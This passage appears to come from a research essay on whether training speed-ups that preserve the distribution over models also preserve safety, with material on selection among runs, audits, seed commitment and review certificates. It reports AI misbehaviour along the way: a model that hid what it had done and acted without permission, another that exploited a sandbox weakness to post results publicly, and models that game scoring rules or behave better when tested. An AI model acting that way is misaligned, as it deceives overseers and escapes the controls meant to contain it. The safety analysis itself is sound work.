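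A harder problem is that every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether an insurer looks at all men, all non-smokers or all male non-smokers. Similarly, a model belongs to the group of all models from its procedure and to the smaller group that score well on a certain test, where the flaw may be rarer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Equality in distribution does not solve it, but it does ensure that flaws are equally common under both procedures within any group defined by features of the model. The comparison between the procedures is therefore the same whichever of these groups a critic considers most relevant.

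How much a developer can infer about one model from the distribution depends on how much models vary. If 99.9% of baseline models have a property, so do 99.9% of the new ones, and the developer can be nearly certain that the deployed model has it. The developer can be much less certain about which harmful prompts the model will refuse, since Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs differ noticeably in this. Near-certainty about each property also doesn't extend to all of them together. If a model has 1,000 independent properties, each normal in 99.9% of models, there is a 63% chance that it is unusual in at least one of them.

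### The objection that nobody could complain

Because the odds are the same, users cannot complain that the change made a flaw more likely, even a flaw that nobody has thought of. They may still have other grounds to object to the change.

However, people can have a claim to a particular result as well as to fair odds. If a lottery has already drawn the winning ticket, its holder can reasonably object to a second draw, even though every ticket would have the same chance as before. Users of an audited model are in a similar position if the developer proposes to replace their model, which has a 0.2% risk, with one whose risk is 2%. Learning that the risk was also 2% before the audit would not reassure them much.

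The baseline's own risk may also be unacceptable, and a change that preserves the distribution preserves that risk. Many industries require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention the "globally at least equivalent" principle in transport and the "substantial equivalence" standard of the US Food and Drug Administration. Such rules make sense if people have good reason to accept the existing system, but they may have no such reason to accept a training procedure. If a company has run its baseline once and the resulting model has served well for a year, that record belongs to the one model, and the procedure's risk is still unknown. By the formula for clean runs given earlier, a single run without the flaw leaves a 95% upper limit of 95% on the share of flawed models.

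The overall risk can also rise even if the chance of the flaw in each run stays the same. If each model has a 2% chance of the flaw, and faster training leads a company to release five separately trained models instead of one, the chance that at least one has it rises from 2% to 9.6%.

### One draw for all users

Suppose a speculative decoder has a 2% chance of making a certain mistake each time it answers a particular request. If a million people make the request, about 20,000 will get the mistake, give or take a few hundred. Now suppose instead that 2% of the models a training procedure produces always make the mistake, and the rest never do. If one of these models answers all the requests, either everyone gets the mistake or nobody does.

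| | A new text for each request | One model for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 140,000 |
| Chance that nobody is affected | Practically zero | 98% |
| Chance that everybody is affected | Practically zero | 2% |

With speculative decoding, an operator can sample 10,000 texts from each decoder and estimate each rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A single trained model gives an observed rate of either 0% or 100%, so the operator can't tell from it that the training procedure's rate is 2%. Philosophers have long pointed out the same problem with defining probability as observed frequency, since a coin tossed once lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias.

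A user who gets a bad text from an ordinary decoder can try again, and in this example the chance of two bad texts in a row is only 0.04%. Trying again doesn't help if the fault is in the model. Cooper and colleagues discuss a made-up lending system in which different training runs would give the same person different credit scores. Once the lender has chosen a model, each person's score is fixed. Suppose 20% of the models that a training procedure produces would reject a certain applicant. If ten banks each train their own model, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, it is 20%. In a philosophical analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite, Creel and Hellman worry more about this kind of systematic exclusion than about arbitrary decisions as such.

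A change that preserves the model distribution preserves all these figures, so shared errors are as likely as they were under the baseline. Sharing a model does make audits more valuable, because checking the model protects everyone who uses it instead of only the reader of a single text.

### A parallel in privacy research

Research on differential privacy has separate definitions for a program and for a particular output of that program. The ordinary limit on the influence of one record covers every possible output, and an analyst works it out before the program runs. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (2024) calls this an ex-ante guarantee. An ex-post guarantee measures the loss of privacy once the output is known.

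Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, introduced the ex-post definition. For an algorithm A and an output o, the loss is the largest value of

log(Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o])

over all pairs of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The ratio measures how strongly the output o favours one dataset over the other. If the loss is at most ε for every possible output, the algorithm is differentially private in the ordinary sense.

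Their example is an analyst who repeats a private computation until the result meets some condition. Suppose each round adds at most 0.1 to the privacy loss. The total loss has no fixed limit in advance, because nobody knows how many rounds the analyst will need. If the analyst stops after three rounds, the loss is at most 0.3, and the output can change an observer's odds about a record by a factor of at most 1.35. After 40 rounds, the loss can be 4 and the factor about 55. People whose records are in the data may reasonably want to know which of these happened.

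The same ratio can compare two training procedures. For a model m, let the loss be log(P′(m)/P(m)), where P is the baseline distribution and P′ the new one. If the distributions are equal, the loss is zero for every model, so the deployed model gives no evidence about which procedure produced it, even if it turns out to be flawed. A guarantee that keeps all probabilities within a factor of 1.01 gives almost the same assurance. A bound of 1% on total variation distance does not, because the new procedure could still have a 1% chance of producing models that the baseline never could, and the deployed model could be one of them.

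In privacy research, the ratio measures the harm itself, so keeping it small for every output protects people whichever output occurs. For a flawed model, the ratio compares only the two procedures, so it can be zero even if the model deceives all its users.

#### Measuring the run that took place

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply the distinction to trained models. Their training algorithm limits each example's influence on a step and then adds random noise. The standard guarantee assumes that every example has the maximum influence at every step. Yu and colleagues argue that people may care more about the model a company will deploy, which depends on the particular training run. They therefore track each example's actual influence at each step and calculate a separate privacy limit for each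 example.

Most examples were much better protected than the standard analysis guaranteed, but the benefit was uneven. On a widely used set of small images, the average ε was 44.2% higher, meaning weaker privacy, for the class the model recognised least accurately than for the class it recognised best.

Such a calculation resembles an audit because it uses information about one run and applies only to that run. Retraining would change each example's influence and require a new calculation. Yu and colleagues can calculate this influence with formulas because the noise at each step has a known distribution. Nobody has a formula for whether a model deceives its users, so an auditor has to rely on tests and accept that they will miss some flaws.

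Publishing or using information about a particular output can also undermine a guarantee. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) gives an example in which a person knows that her record is not in a dataset. From the program's output and her own ex-post loss, she can work out the secret that the program was meant to protect. The original guarantee did not account for publishing the loss. Similarly, an audit can undermine premise 3 if the developer uses the results to choose among several models.

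#### What survives further processing

Ordinary differential privacy still holds after any later processing of the output, as long as that processing doesn't use the data again. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, examined whether this is also true of ex-post guarantees. They treat the claimed privacy limit as part of the output and ask whether it stays valid after someone transforms the rest. The limit stays valid under the original definition by Ligett and colleagues, at least in the discrete and continuous cases the proof covers. It can become invalid under a later definition that allows the privacy loss to exceed the limit with a small probability δ.

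If two training procedures are equal in distribution, fine-tuning their models in the same way produces models that are also equal in distribution. But fine-tuning can invalidate an audit result. A model that refused harmful requests during an audit may comply with many of them after further training on harmless data, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Fraser and colleagues. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model should therefore audit the version that users will get.

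## Choosing among runs, and reviewing changes to training

The argument about a single deployed model assumed that nobody had picked it from several. But developers may train several models and release the one with the best score, or abandon a run that goes badly and start again. A faster training procedure can preserve the distribution over models that each run might produce and still change the distribution over released models, because developers can choose from more runs.

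### Keeping the best of several runs

Suppose that 5% of runs yield a model with a flaw that also raises its score, so that a flawed model always beats a sound one. The developer trains n models independently and releases the one with the highest score. That model is sound only if all n are sound, so it has the flaw with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This risk is 5% for one run, 9.75% for two and about 40% for ten. If a speed-up halves the cost of a run and the developer spends the savings on a second run, the risk nearly doubles, even though each run has the same distribution as before.

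Smaller speed-ups also matter. In experiments by Iso and colleagues, speculative decoding made whole training steps up to 1.41 times as fast. At that speed, 14 runs fit in the time that ten used to take, and the risk rises from 40% to 51%.

Some flaws could plausibly raise a model's score. A model that exploits mistakes in the scoring rule gets a higher score, and a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them may too. Other flaws lower the score, so selecting by score helps to avoid them. The table shows the chance that the released model has the flaw in four cases. The third column assumes that scores otherwise follow a normal distribution.

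| Runs | Flawed models always score higher | The flaw adds one standard deviation to the score | The flaw does not affect the score | Flawed models always score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 7.5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 5% | Practically zero |

The second column is also the upper limit on the risk for any way of choosing, since a developer can release a flawed model only if at least one run produces one. Choosing among n runs therefore multiplies the risk by at most n. If 0.1% of models have a flaw, choosing among ten runs raises the risk of releasing a model with that flaw to at most about 1%.

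Selection preserves the guarantee if the number of runs and the rule for choosing stay the same. The developer then applies the same rule to the same number of independent models, each with the same distribution as before, so the released model also has the same distribution as before. If the guarantee is only approximate, the distance between the released model's old and new distributions can grow with the number of runs. If the total variation distance is 1% per run, it can be almost 10% for the best of ten.

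Choosing the run with the best score may help less than it seems to. Among Keller Jordan's image classifiers, the best run on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. A developer who picks the top-scoring run may be selecting mostly for luck, plus any traits the scoring rule wrongly rewards.

### Trying again after a failure

Developers can also train until a model passes a test. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.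 OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement-learning runs.

Training again is clearly better than releasing a model that has failed its audit, but it carries a higher risk of releasing a flawed model than stopping does. Suppose that half of all runs yield a flawed model, and that the developer uses the audit from the earlier example, which misses a tenth of flawed models. If the developer trains once and releases the model only if it passes, the chance of releasing a flawed model is 5%. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, the chance is about 9%. A model that passes is just as likely to be flawed in either case, but the developer who keeps training always ends up releasing one. Faster training allows more attempts, so it can move a developer's risk from 5% towards 9%.

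This calculation assumes that every attempt uses the same procedure. A developer will usually try to fix the fault before trying again, which changes the procedure and could lower the share of flawed models. The fix could also teach flawed models to pass the audit. If half of the flawed models passed instead of a tenth, and the share of flawed models stayed at 50%, a third of the models that passed would be flawed.

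OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a repair of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) so it could post results to a public website. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added monitoring. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. That is evidence for the repair, but the repaired training procedure is new, and there is no proof that it gives the same distribution over trained models as the old one.

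### How a speed-up affects later decisions

Restarts during a run are another form of selection. The loss sometimes rises suddenly during training, and developers return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and continue with different data or a different data order. Suppose that 5% of continuations from a certain checkpoint acquire a flaw, and that the loss never spikes in these but spikes in half of the others. Without restarts, the finished model has the flaw with probability 5%. If the developer restarts after a spike, but at most once, the probability rises to 7.4%. It approaches 9.5% as more restarts are allowed.

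A restart rule that the developer fixes beforehand is part of the training procedure. If the rule depends only on the state of training, a change that preserves the distribution of every step also preserves the effect of the restarts. But if the developer restarts whenever there is time to spare, a change that makes training faster also leads to more restarts.

The same distinction applies to early stopping, where a developer ends training once a score stops improving, or releases the best checkpoint instead of the last. A speed-up leaves the candidates unchanged if the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, but not if they save one every hour, because more steps then pass between checkpoints.

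Safety rules can also depend on elapsed time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In the reasoning-model experiment of Iso and colleagues, 30 minutes was enough for about ten training steps with ordinary decoding and 13 with speculative decoding. A faster run can therefore complete more steps before staff pause it, which may produce a different model. The rule may still be sensible, since staff need time to investigate, but a proof about the individual training steps does not cover the rule's effect.

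Developers may also use the saved time to train longer. Equality in distribution compares the two procedures after the same number of steps, so it doesn't cover a run with 41% more steps. Longer training can bring new effects. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, for example, small models trained in random order began to get worse late in the run.

More frequent releases raise the chance that at least one model released in a year has the flaw. If each independent run has a 5% chance of producing it, that chance is 18.5% with four releases a year and 46% with twelve. On average, users still spend 5% of the year with a flawed model, because each model is in use for a shorter time. If the harm is irreversible, though, the chance of releasing any flawed model matters more than the average time users spend with one. Monthly releases also leave less time to evaluate each model.

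This is not an argument against faster training. A developer could use the saved time to evaluate the one model, which would not change the model's distribution and would improve the chance of catching a flaw. But the proof does not cover how the developer uses the time.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

A developer can select among runs without finishing more than one. Suppose they start ten runs with different seeds, look at them after 1% of the steps and continue only the most promising. The records may show only one completed run, but the developer chose its seed with some knowledge of the result. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances mattered much less after the first 0.5% of training, which suggests that an early look could reveal a good deal about the finished model.

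The proofs require the random choices to follow the distribution the procedure specifies. In the toy learner, someone who trains on several orders and then picks one that ended at 4 is certain to get 4, even though the shuffling code is still uniform. A favourite seed such as 42 is likewise harmless only until the developer has seen what it produces under the current procedure.

One remedy is to derive the seed from the data, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose. Their aim is to let an auditor check which data a developer trained on. They use a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string that looks random and changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. For training examples d₁ to dₖ, the seed is

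s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₖ) ∘ c),

where ∘ joins strings end to end and c is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public formulas then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data, and an auditor who has the hashes can repeat the calculation.

The developer must fix the data before learning the starting weights or the order of the data. This defends against the forged training histories described by Thudi and colleagues, because a developer has to know the weights to construct a batch that moves them in a chosen direction. It also prevents the developer from choosing particular starting weights or a particular order directly.

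Developers can still choose the number c, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Choi and colleagues include it so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. A developer can therefore train with c = 1, 2 and 3 and keep the best model. A developer acting in bad faith could exploit this freedom too, so the method makes misuse harder but not impossible. To prevent honest selection as well, the developer would have to fix c before the first run and record every run, including those stopped early.

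The record has to list runs rather than seeds. Chang and colleagues found that hardware effects can make two runs with the same seed produce different models, so a developer could repeat one seed several times and choose among the results.

Choi and colleagues also describe a way to check that a run followed its registered order without repeating the run bit for bit. A language model temporarily fits text it has just trained on better than comparable text it hasn't seen. In their experiments with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, this effect was largest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text. An auditor can look for this pattern using 1% of the data, which they estimate takes 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The method doesn't detect small additions of data, and Choi and colleagues present it as a heuristic, not a proof.

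It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training texts, so nobody can hash them in advance. A developer can still fix beforehand the order of the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling, but an auditor needs another way to check the rollouts. This gap is awkward because speculative decoding is most useful in that kind of training.

### What a reviewer could do with the guarantee

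Suppose a company must show how each change to its training affects the values of its models. Testing can rarely settle this, but a proof that the change preserves the distribution over trained models, together with evidence that the code meets the proof's assumptions, shows that the change does not affect the probability that a model has any given values. A reviewer could then reasonably waive a separate study.

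The reviewer would still have to require an evaluation of the finished model because, as the audit example showed, a retrained model can have a flaw that its audited predecessor lacked. Evaluation also has to continue after release, since OpenAI writes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The guarantee keeps the probability of unanticipated behaviours the same as under the baseline, and does not reduce it.

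To justify a waiver, the developer would need to write a certificate stating exactly what the proof covers. The table lists what the certificate should include, filled in for a switch from ordinary to speculative decoding in reinforcement learning.

| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The baseline | A named version of the code, data and settings, including the sampling temperature and the number of steps |
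| The object preserved | The distribution over weights, together with the saved state of the training algorithm |
| Exact or approximate | Exact in exact arithmetic, with no proven bound on the effect of rounding |
| Assumptions about hardware and timing | The new software computes the same token probabilities apart from rounding. Every batch waits for all its rollouts, and length limits count tokens rather than seconds |
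| Whether selection is covered | Covers one run, or the best of three by a stated score. Does not cover extra runs, restarts or training steps paid for with the saved time |

The baseline entry keeps readers from applying earlier evidence to the wrong version. If the company studied version 1 carefully, made an untested change to produce version 2, and then proved that version 3 equals version 2, the certificate doesn't connect version 3 to the study of version 1.

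The object in the example includes the weights and the saved state so that the certificate still holds if training continues.

The entry on timing is the easiest for a developer to get wrong, because speed-ups change timing by design. A reviewer should ask whether anything in the system depends on timing, including data loading, the choice of finished rollouts and the safety alerts.

For the entry on selection, the company has to promise in advance how many runs it will make, how it will choose among them and what it will do if all of them fail. A mathematical proof can't replace this promise. The company also has to keep a record that a reviewer can check. It can still make more runs than it promised, but the certificate then covers each run and not the choice of the released model.

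A certificate should lapse when one of its assumptions stops holding, for instance after a software update that makes the system train on whichever rollouts finish first.

### Sorting changes for review

A reviewer could sort changes by the kind of evidence available. Iso and colleagues list several methods that speed up reinforcement learning by changing it: generating rollouts with slightly outdated weights while updates continue, reusing old rollouts, generating at lower numerical precision, and skipping prompts that seem uninformative. These may all work well, but the proof for speculative decoding doesn't cover them.

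| Change | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one uniform shuffle with another | Proof | Every order stays equally likely |
| Regrouping texts within a batch | Proof | The update uses the same sum |
| Speculative decoding with the exact rule and fixed batches | Proof | Every batch of rollouts keeps its probability |
| New chips or a new software release | Test | Only rounding should differ, but nobody can bound its effect |
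| Generating rollouts at lower precision | Test | The token probabilities change slightly |
| Generating rollouts with older weights than before | Test | The texts come from a different version of the model |
| Accepting more draft tokens than the exact rule allows | Test | The rollouts lean towards the draft |
| Larger batches with an adjusted learning rate | Test | The known theorems are approximate |
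| New data, or a new order of training stages | Full review | The model learns from different material |
| A new scoring rule for rollouts | Full review | Training rewards different behaviour |
| Training against failures seen in use | Full review | The change is meant to alter behaviour |

Every proof should come with the code checks described earlier. For changes that need a test, the developer can use an equivalence test with a margin for each property. The test can miss a rare fault, which is tolerable when there is good reason to expect a small effect, as with new chips. A change needs a full review if it fails the test, or if the possible harm is too rare and too serious to rely on any affordable test.

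Full review covers changes that developers make to get a different model. The distribution is supposed to change, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is the same. The reviewer instead has to ask whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

A change's group depends on how the developer implements it, not on its name. Speculative decoding belongs in the first group if it uses the exact acceptance rule and in the second if it uses a lenient one. Developers also tend to make several changes at once, as the Marin team did when it replaced its shuffle and some of its data together. Such a combination needs the strictest review that any of its parts needs, and a proof about the shuffle can at most narrow down where a difference came from.

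### Developers' current rules

No developer appears to have published a rule that exempts a change to training because a proof shows that it preserves the distribution over trained models. The closest current document is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

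OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They call for reviews of the training data, penalties for models that exploit their tests, and limits that block progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the approval process. A second staff member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then conduct a review, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

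A certificate could fit into this process. Mowshowitz's summary of the guidelines lists the analysis of earlier runs among the safeguards, but after an ordinary change to the training code, it is unclear how informative those runs still are. If the change preserves the distribution, they come from the same distribution as the next run, at least if the model starts from the same weights and trains on the same data. Whoever writes the dissent could then concentrate on the assumptions about rounding, timing and selection. In practice, successive frontier runs usually differ in many ways at once, so a certificate would help mainly with changes a company makes purely for speed.

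Other published rules tie reviews to a stage of development or to scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An early version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least each time the effective computing power used for training doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Under such a rule, a new shuffle would not trigger tests by itself, but a developer who used a speed-up to train for twice as long would have to run them.

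Companies currently justify continued training on other grounds as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A certificate would not have replaced those smaller runs, because showing that a fast and a slow procedure produce the same distribution over trained models at one scale does not show how models behave at a larger one.

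Developers sometimes carry test results over from one model to another. *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of OpenAI's report on its o1 models, says that the company tested a nearly final version and then improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that its earlier frontier testing results still applied, since the base model was the same and the improvements were incremental. It ran other safety tests on a later version. The judgement may well have been right, but it concerns the similarity of two particular models, one of which was trained further from the other, so a proof about distributions could not have supported it. The changes were also meant to alter behaviour, so they would belong under full review in the table above.
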